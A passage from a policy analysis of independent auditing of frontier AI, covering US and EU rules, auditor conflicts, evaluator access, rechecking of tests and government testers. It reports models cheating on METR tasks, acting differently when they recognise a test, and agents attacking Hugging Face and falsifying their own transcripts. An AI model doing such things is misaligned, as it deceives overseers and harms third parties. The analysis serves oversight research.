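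The auditor gives its report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would be useful to a regulator that obtained the report.

Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, found that California had never required independent AI audits, despite many attempts to pass such a law. Legislators removed an annual audit requirement from the bill that became the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. California may therefore open a registry for audit services in 2029 even though no state law requires developers to buy them.

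### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

Illinois requires some AI developers to be audited but does not license the auditors. The requirement comes from the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the act applies to developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million, which must hire a third party each year to check their compliance. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

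The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them. Disclosure lets the attorney general give less weight to a compromised report, but the committee's summary doesn't mention a licence that the state could revoke. Illinois laws passed in May normally take effect the following January, so developers' first audits are probably not due yet.

According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia's law, HB 797, only directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license independent auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigned for audit laws, and its staff testified for the California bills.

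The most complete of these American proposals is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, set their conflict rules, review their results and suspend those that failed to comply. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year. Because developers would still choose their own auditors from the licensed list, auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies they audit, which the Gujarat experiment removed.

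### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

A developer that follows the safety chapter must test its model itself and also have it tested by qualified independent evaluators, whom the developer chooses. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The first exception lets the developer make the initial judgement that a new model resembles an old one, and Boeing's case for the 737 MAX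 began with a similar judgement. The second reflects how small the market for qualified evaluators is.

The EU does not accredit these evaluators, so it cannot withdraw their approval, but the Commission can question whether a developer has met its duties. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which makes the regulator the evaluator's client. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with such work.

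| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Rules on conflicts | Who can withdraw approval | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | "Independent", not defined | Nobody | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, at market rates | No pay tied to results; no operational or management dependence | State agency | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
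| California AB 1405 | Developer | Developer | No impairing interests; no self-review; 12-month bar on former employees | State agency, which refers accountants to their own board | Signed; registry due by January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Auditor discloses conflicts | No licence to withdraw | Signed in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Federal centre would set them | Federal centre | Discussion draft |
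| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer | Evaluator must be independent of the developer | No accreditation to withdraw | Voluntary way to meet duties in force |

### Would a licensed market protect the public or the developers?

Supporters of a licensed private market argue that governments cannot hire enough experts or rewrite technical rules quickly enough. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve them, and developers must buy the services of one of these organisations. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and the Alliance for Secure AI made a similar case for SB 813. The Alliance said that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before anyone applied them.

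A certificate may do more to protect a developer in court than to prevent harm. The first AI version of SB 813 gave a developer an affirmative defence if a state-approved body had certified its model, so someone injured by the model could have proved every part of an ordinary claim and still lost. Legislators then reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence, and later removed that too. Under the law that Newsom signed, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it.

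Removing the defence was right, mainly because it would have rewarded lenient evaluators. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and the certificate saves the developer $50 million in expected damages. The developer would gladly pay several times the normal fee to an evaluator it could rely on to approve the model, and evaluators would know this. A strict evaluator would lose clients, as strict exhaust-testing garages do. Without the defence, a jury may still give a favourable audit too much weight, but the injured person's lawyers can at least ask who paid for it.

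Without the defence, however, a California developer has little reason to hire a designated organisation. Supporters of SB 813 may hope that insurers or business customers will ask for an audit, or that other states will require one. A direct duty like the one in Illinois is simpler and, unlike a legal shield, does not make a lenient evaluator more valuable to the developer.

Technology trade associations argued against requiring audits because the market for them was weak. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and asked for professional standards, confidentiality duties and consequences for misconduct. These requests are reasonable, but few firms will invest in becoming evaluators before anyone has to hire them, so a legislature that waits for a mature profession may wait a long time. TechNet also warned that state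 rules could conflict, since Ohio was considering its own verification organisations and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. To limit duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits done for similar purposes where it can. That would save money, but it could also let a developer seek out the state with the most lenient auditors.

Some developers now ask for mandatory assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In 2024 Anthropic argued that governments should develop outside testing gradually, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He wanted it to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He named the FAA as a model, and the FAA leaves most certification work to designees.

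Anthropic's accompanying proposal is more demanding than the laws that have passed. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer and could publish its disagreements with the developer's account of the risks. Governments would explore licensing evaluators, and would fund them or arrange pooled funding. Large, well-funded companies can bear the cost of such rules more easily than small rivals, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour the proposal. But it would also give up control over its own evaluators, which a company seeking only a competitive advantage would be unlikely to offer.

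Audit firms have been among the most eager commentators, and nearly all of them want rules that would bring them work. The founder of BABL AI, which audits algorithms, testified for AB 1405. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. The exhaust-test studies support this argument. But a licensing rule that keeps out careless firms may also keep out capable new ones, and established firms benefit from both.

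In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), EY explains the accord to company directors. EY has long audited the accounts of Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. If it also assessed their AI controls, a harsh report could endanger its audit fees. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024, and Deloitte began supplying Anthropic's Claude to hundreds of thousands of its staff in 2025. These ties may not influence anyone's judgement, but they reduce the number of large firms that could plausibly claim to be independent of every developer.

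### Standards proposed by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, has published its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, their access to the model and what they can disclose. AEF-1 is voluntary, so its effect depends on evaluators turning down work that doesn't meet it. If every organisation able to test for a particular danger refused such work, a developer could not replace a demanding evaluator with a more accommodating one. However, a developer can still hire a firm outside the forum, and that firm would count just as much under the accord.

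Brundage and colleagues borrow more from financial auditing. They propose limiting the share of revenue an auditor may earn from one client, barring auditors from holding shares in the companies they assess, and imposing cooling-off periods. They also propose an overseer to accredit auditors and inspect their work. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies.

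The ban on shares is the easiest of these to adopt, because an evaluator can comply by selling them. It would need an exception for broad investment funds, since almost any pension holds some Alphabet and Nvidia shares. The ban is harder to apply to former employees of a private developer, who may own shares they cannot freely sell. Evaluators often recruit such people for their knowledge, and would have to keep them off audits of their old employer until they no longer owned the shares.

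### The arithmetic of a small market

A limit on revenue from one client is much harder to apply. If an evaluator has n clients that pay equal fees, and a share s of its revenue comes from other work, each client supplies

(1 − s) ÷ n

of its revenue. An evaluator with five clients and no other work gets 20 percent from each. British ethical rules generally stop an audit firm from regularly earning more than 10 percent of its fees from one listed client. The EU's threshold is 15 percent, and an auditor that exceeds it for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee.

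With five clients, the evaluator needs (1 − s) ÷ 5 ≤ 0.15 to stay within the 15 percent limit, so at least 25 percent of its revenue must come from elsewhere. The 10 percent limit requires at least 50 percent from elsewhere.

| Developers paying equal fees | Share from each, with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 55% | 70% |
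| 5 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 14% | None | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | None | None |

An evaluator that worked only for the accord's six signatories would exceed both limits. Fees would be unequal in practice, which would raise the largest client's share further. If one developer paid half of the evaluator's AI fees, the evaluator would need to earn 70 percent of its income from sources other than AI fees to bring that client's share down to 15 percent.

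The limits would therefore exclude specialist evaluators and admit the large accounting firms, whose revenue is so large that no AI contract would come close to 10 percent of it. That is counterproductive if the aim is to find people who can test a model. The limits would also make the accounting firms seem more independent than they may be, because the partner in charge of a client may depend heavily on that client even if the firm does not.

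Some specialists avoid client fees. METR, for example, relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. A developer who dislikes an evaluation therefore can't cut METR's income, but METR still needs that developer's cooperation for the next one. Donors can also change their priorities or have investments in AI companies. Donations also seem unlikely to cover compulsory audits across an industry.

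### Rotation with two or three candidates

Rotation needs at least one competent and independent replacement for each evaluator. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 illustrates how specialised the field is. METR tested whether the model could carry out long tasks alone, Apollo Research looked for deception, Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) tested its ability to help with cyberattacks, and SecureBio worked on biological risks. Transluce, FAR.AI, RAND and a few others do related work. By this rough count there are perhaps ten organisations, but probably only two or three could take over any one of these jobs at short notice. The accord and the Illinois law will no doubt attract more firms.

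Audit firms such as Schellman and A-LIGN add to the supply of people who can examine a developer's controls, but not necessarily to the supply of people who can find out whether a model would help build a weapon. Desai argues that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise, which is a reason to count them separately.

With so few candidates, rotation could encourage evaluators to go easy on each other, which is less likely in a larger market. Suppose six developers share three evaluators, with two clients each. When the terms end, the evaluators exchange clients, and each begins to review work that one of the others has just finished. In Chinese financial audits, the prospect of a successor reading the files seems to have made departing partners stricter. In this example, however, the departing evaluator is also about to read its successor's files at another developer, so both may find it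 convenient to be lenient.

Changing evaluators would also waste scarce knowledge, so for now it makes more sense to change only the person who leads the assessment. Neither California law requires even that. A legislature could add that requirement without much burden, along with the 12-month cooling-off period that was dropped from AB 1405. The cooling-off period should cover the people who lead or sign an assessment, but not every junior tester.

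### Assignment and pooled fees

Random assignment would work less well for AI evaluation than the Gujarat result might suggest. The Gujarat experiment covered hundreds of plants and used standard measurements, so one qualified auditor could replace another. If there are only three AI evaluators and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between two. A developer could also give research grants to all the likely candidates and be on good terms with whichever one was chosen.

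The important part of the Gujarat reform was that the company did not choose its auditor, and this feature can be kept without a lottery. A public body could match each developer with an evaluator for a fixed term of perhaps three years, based on skills and conflicts of interest, and publish its reasons. The developer could object to a conflict or a security risk but could not propose its own candidate. Officials can have favourites too, so the body should draw at random whenever two or more candidates are equally suitable.

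Pooled fees transfer better, and they largely solve the problem with revenue limits. For example, if six developers paid a total of $20 million a year into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the largest paid half, its money would still supply half of the evaluators' fees. But it would owe the same $10 million the next year whatever they wrote about its models. Revenue limits are a rough way to reduce a client's power to punish an auditor by leaving, so they are unnecessary if the client cannot leave.

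Contributions to the pooled fund would have to be compulsory, or a developer could punish the whole fund by withdrawing. Someone other than the developers would also have to control the money. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, put more than $10 million into a fund for AI safety research through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. This shows that competitors are willing to pool money for this kind of work, but an industry association is a poor choice to decide which evaluator gets paid. The PCAOB is a better precedent because it is financed largely by a compulsory levy on listed companies. Its budget is shrinking, however, and evaluators paid from a public fund would likewise be exposed to pressure from politicians instead of clients.

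Pooling funds without assigning evaluators to developers would achieve much less, because evaluators would still have to compete for clients. Anthropic's proposal includes pooled funding but has the developer engage the evaluator, so it would need to add assignment. No government has yet adopted either measure for frontier AI, except where it does the testing or hires the testers itself.

### What an accreditor could check

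Accrediting evaluators requires knowing what good evaluation looks like. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An accreditor that approved a fixed list of tests could therefore end up certifying skill in methods that no longer reveal anything. The only widely recognised American framework for managing AI risk, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary and was not written to test evaluators.

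Some requirements change more slowly. An accreditor can check today whether an evaluator has undisclosed financial ties, protects confidential information, keeps records that someone else could follow, and states clearly what it did not examine. California could include all of these checks in its criteria well before 2028. The state would be wise to describe accreditation modestly, because a developer will be tempted to present a certificate of good record-keeping as proof that its model is safe.

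A practical test gives better evidence of an evaluator's competence than a list of staff qualifications. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. An accreditor could set applicants a similar problem, with a new model each time, much as laboratory proficiency tests use prepared samples. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so passing would show only a minimum of skill.

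The California agency will need people who can set and mark such an exercise. Opponents of SB 813 complained that the seven-member commission in an earlier version could not master every field in which people use AI. Legislators replaced it with the Government Operations Agency and working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing developers. The engineers know the systems well, but they would be helping to decide who may assess their own employers. The agency can limit that conflict of interest by taking technical advice from the engineers while having its own staff set the final criteria and decide on each evaluator.

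The agency should also accredit evaluators separately for each kind of risk. An organisation that is excellent at biology may know little about cyberattacks, and a general licence would not show which risks it can assess well. Separate approvals would let the agency suspend an evaluator from the work it does badly and keep using it for the rest. Where only one evaluator is approved for a given risk, the agency should start training or funding a second before it has reason to suspend the first.

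## Giving AI evaluators access, rechecking their tests and reserving cases for government

An accredited evaluator with no stake in the result can still misjudge a model it has had little chance to examine. In most evaluations in 2026, the developer decided how much access the evaluator had and for how long.

### What an evaluator needs to see

With the minimum level of access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. It can reveal a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks one, because an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible requests.

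Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that block risky questions and answers. If a model doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is incapable of it or the safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because a criminal who got past the safeguards could use any capability the model has. The evaluator therefore needs a version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and the finished product, to measure how well the safeguards work.

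Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may show that a model recognised a test or failed a task deliberately. Developers often give ordinary users only a summary, so evaluators need the original. They also need to know how the developer trained the model, because penalising suspicious reasoning may simply teach a model to leave it out of the text.

With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who only reads answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, while one with grey-box access could calculate its probability directly from the word probabilities. Grey-box access may also let the evaluator train the model further, which can bring out abilities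 that ordinary requests don't reveal.

White-box access covers the whole network. Charnock and colleagues expect it to give the most accurate results, but it also makes the developer's technology easiest to copy. An evaluator can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

Training and testing records help the evaluator decide where to look. If the training data included a lot of virology, for example, the evaluator should spend more time on the biology tests. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can presumably explain which documents matter.

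In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evidence from factory audits supports her concern, since auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they already knew. Limiting each evaluator's stay to a few weeks seems a reasonable compromise. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

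### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much a reader can rely on the conclusion. A level 1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, while a level 2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. The cost figures are rough estimates, and Brundage and colleagues set the dates for levels 3 and 4 on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

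| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and reasoning text of several versions, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
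| 3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

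A level 1 audit can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company. Developers run many versions at once, including internal ones with more permissions than the public product, so an auditor who examines only the flagship may miss the riskiest version. California has begun to address this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a state law that requires frontier developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the developers write these summaries themselves.

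Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 is worth the extra money mainly because the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, and so can discover if the developer reported only favourable results.

The best-documented evaluations of 2026 were still closer to level 1. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could question the final model and a version without safeguards, and read the original reasoning text. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and described some internal incidents. METR's list of what it received does not include access to the model's internals. METR warned that future models might learn to evade the developer's monitoring, and that an evaluator could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

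### Time before release

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists shorter periods. An AI model collected these figures from public documents, and miclchen spot-checked them. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in August 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days and the American government's testers had one week. SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Developers disclose the time for only some evaluations, so these cases may not be typical.

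Apollo Research also had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Declining was more useful to the public than a rushed favourable report. Where the law requires an outside assessment, a regulator could treat the requirement as unmet if the evaluator declines to complete one. The developer would then have a commercial reason to allow enough time.

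Charnock and colleagues point out that over a longer period of 20 business days, a model may change so much that the evaluator tests something different from the released version. To avoid this, the evaluator could develop its tests on an early version and run them on the finished one in the last week or so.

### Rechecking tests within each report

Sampling whole reports, as a regulator might with pollution audits, would not work well for frontier AI because there are so few reports. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, with one report per release. If 5 percent of reports are false, a regulator that checks five of the 24 at random has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding a false one. A 95 percent chance would require 59 checks, more than twice the number of reports.

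The regulator could instead repeat a random share of the tests within every report. If a report contains 200 test results and 5 percent of them are false, repeating 59 tests gives at least a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false result. The regulator should choose which tests to repeat only after the evaluator files the report, so that the evaluator cannot take special care with them.

An evaluator could still leave embarrassing tests out of the report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which evaluators state how they deal with unreported results and whether they tested the released model or another version. It also suggests cryptographic commitments for material that evaluators cannot publish. The evaluator calculates a short code from its complete file of tests and results and publishes it. The code reveals practically nothing about the file,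 but it would no longer match if anyone later changed the file. An evaluator that published one code for its plan before testing and another for its results before the draw would find it hard to drop a test unnoticed.

The rechecker should always repeat the few tests that the release decision depends on and choose the rest at random, because a random sample can easily miss a single decisive error.

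An honest repeat may also give a different result, because AI models often answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt, and two laboratories each make 100 attempts. In 95 percent of cases their scores will differ by no more than about 14 percentage points, since

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.14

With 400 attempts each, the margin of error falls to about 7 points. A regulator that used rechecks to set evaluators' pay, as the Gujarat researchers did, should ignore differences within that margin unless nearly all of them favour the developer.

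Grading rules can affect a test's result far more than chance does. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Another laboratory could reproduce every attempt and still publish an estimate 24 times as high if it graded the cheating differently. Evaluators should therefore set their grading rules before they see the results, and whoever rechecks their work should regrade some of the original transcripts as well as repeat the tests.

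Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce reported that frontier models gave more cautious answers when the person asking seemed to work at an AI company, although the effects were small on average. According to Krywko, older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning text that they had recognised the person asking, but newer ones do not. A second evaluator would probably get the same misleading answers, so a recheck can show that the first evaluator was honest but not that the model is safe.

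Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not seem to think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. He is right about dangerous abilities, which an evaluator has to look for deliberately. But ordinary use is a good check on how a model tends to behave, and an evaluator with access to records of that use could see whether a model that was honest in tests was also honest with customers.

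Some test material is too dangerous to send to a second laboratory. Charnock and colleagues note that a full transcript of a biology test may contain hazardous details about particular pathogens. Only screened people at a secure site should repeat such tests, and a government is the obvious body to provide the people and the site.

### When a finding expires

An evaluator's finding applies to the version it tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, but that the British institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

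A model can become more dangerous without being retrained if the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For example, a finding about the safeguards would lapse when the developer changed a classifier, while a finding about the model's knowledge of chemistry would remain valid until the developer retrained the model.

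If the developer decides which changes are significant, the regulator has the same problem that the FAA had with Boeing. Level 2 auditors would partly avoid this problem by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the public model with those of the tested one. This could reveal a substituted model but would be less likely to reveal a new internal use. Developers should therefore have to report every change to any setting on an agreed list, however minor they think it is. They should also keep an unaltered copy of each tested version, or nobody will be able to recheck the original results.

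Developers change their systems constantly, so a full evaluation after every update would be impractical. Charnock and colleagues think black-box testing may be enough for a minor update to an existing model. A short automatic test could screen each update and trigger a longer evaluation if the results fell outside the expected margin.

### Which findings government should make itself

The FAA decides which items to keep for itself partly by how severe a failure would be and how novel the design is, and the same considerations apply to AI. Classified weapons tests are the clearest case for government to keep. A private evaluator without security clearance may not recognise that an answer comes close to a secret weapon design, and officials cannot tell the evaluator why it does. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the American government's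 agreements with developers support testing in classified settings, and that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Government should also determine when a model first crosses a danger threshold, the point at which its developer's own safety policy says it needs stronger safeguards. The first model to cross a threshold will depend on safeguards that nobody has used at that level of danger. Officials should test the model and its safeguards, then let accredited evaluators assess later models of the same kind.

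The developer usually measures first and has a reason to report a score just below the threshold. METR relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A government could set a reporting level well below each threshold, so that officials would begin testing before the developer had to admit its model was dangerous.

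Cases involving new kinds of training are harder to reserve for government, because officials may understand a new method less well than private evaluators do. Officials can still examine the assumptions that the method might undermine. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its reasoning text, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. If a developer adopted that kind of training, evaluators would have to stop treating the text as reliable. The 2020 aviation law requires the FAA to validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the finding. Officials could similarly decide what evaluators may assume about a new training method and leave the testing to the evaluators.

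### The government testers

Governments will have to be selective because their testing bodies are small. The American centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a level 2 audit costs $1 million, that budget would pay for ten audits if the centre did nothing else. The earlier example had 24 releases.

| Body | What it examines | Legal basis | Resources |
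|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary agreements with developers | $10 million a year |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Advanced cyber abilities, through a classified process | Executive order; developers take part voluntarily | Not public |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemical and biological risks; safeguards; loss of human control | Voluntary agreements with developers | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 |
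| EU AI Office | Compliance with the AI Act; systemic risks | AI Act, with power to demand access | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |

CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with it. Desmarais (2026) lists the risks CAISSI tests for.

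The NSA's role comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the agency's director decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The EU code sets a similar period, 20 business days, as a minimum rather than a maximum. The order also says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the NSA's finding cannot block a release.

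The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse. But the office's staff have many other duties, and it depends partly on hired experts for technical work. Britain has a comparatively large technical team, but that team needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model.

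In the United States, the government's own independence is now in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Closer ties to the president make it easier for a developer with friends in the White House to appeal against an unwelcome finding, much as Boeing's managers could appeal to managers at the FAA. Some people argue that these ties might also bring the centre more money.

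Secrecy makes such interference harder to detect. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish its testing framework, including which models it covers. The administration later declined to produce key documents that a nonprofit had sought through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government has good reasons to keep the questions in a weapons test secret, but much weaker ones for concealing which models it tested, when it tested them and whether it asked for changes.

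The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the defence department, so they are more exposed to pressure from the government than from developers.

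Private companies already help design the government's tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes chemistry tests from Scale AI that should help agencies judge a model's risk. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so the government would be wise to have someone else check those tests before using them on Meta's models or its competitors'.

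### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let METR investigate the agents' behaviour under an agreement reached on 29 July. The agreement was voluntary, and OpenAI set many of its terms.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee, as usual, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, and the agreement limited METR to seven questions about matters such as the agents' reasoning and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. METR could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked,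 how extensive the security breach was or how the company planned to prevent another. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes of the behaviour in training, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI also selected the records. At first it gave METR about 285 transcripts of the agents' work. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. It concluded that its collection included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This was a sensible way to test whether the company's selection had left much out.

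METR still could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, though nine OpenAI researchers answered its questions in some depth. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. METR also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. An evaluator that relies on a developer's logs therefore needs to know whether the model could have altered them.

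OpenAI controlled much of the publication. It could remove any non-public information, although METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote the agents' original reasoning only 30 times. METR stated that, except where the report said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR accepted some of OpenAI's suggestions on emphasis and tone, and acknowledged that it wanted to keep developers willing to invite outsiders and that this had affected some of its editorial decisions. METR stood by its findings, and its openness about the pressure makes them more credible.

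The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI had not used the review to change the conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

After a serious incident, a public body should decide the scope of the inquiry and have the power to demand records. It could still hire METR to do the technical work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that redactions protect sensitive information but not hide findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Amodei has accepted the same limit for Anthropic. If the developer and the investigator disagree about redacting a passage, an official with security clearance could read it and decide.

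## Protecting the independence of safety staff inside AI developers

METR relied heavily on OpenAI's own researchers when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Employees like them can notice a problem months before an outside evaluator sees the model. But unlike Boeing's unit members, they don't make findings that the law requires before a release, so their influence depends mostly on rules their employer wrote and can change.

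### Who decides on a release

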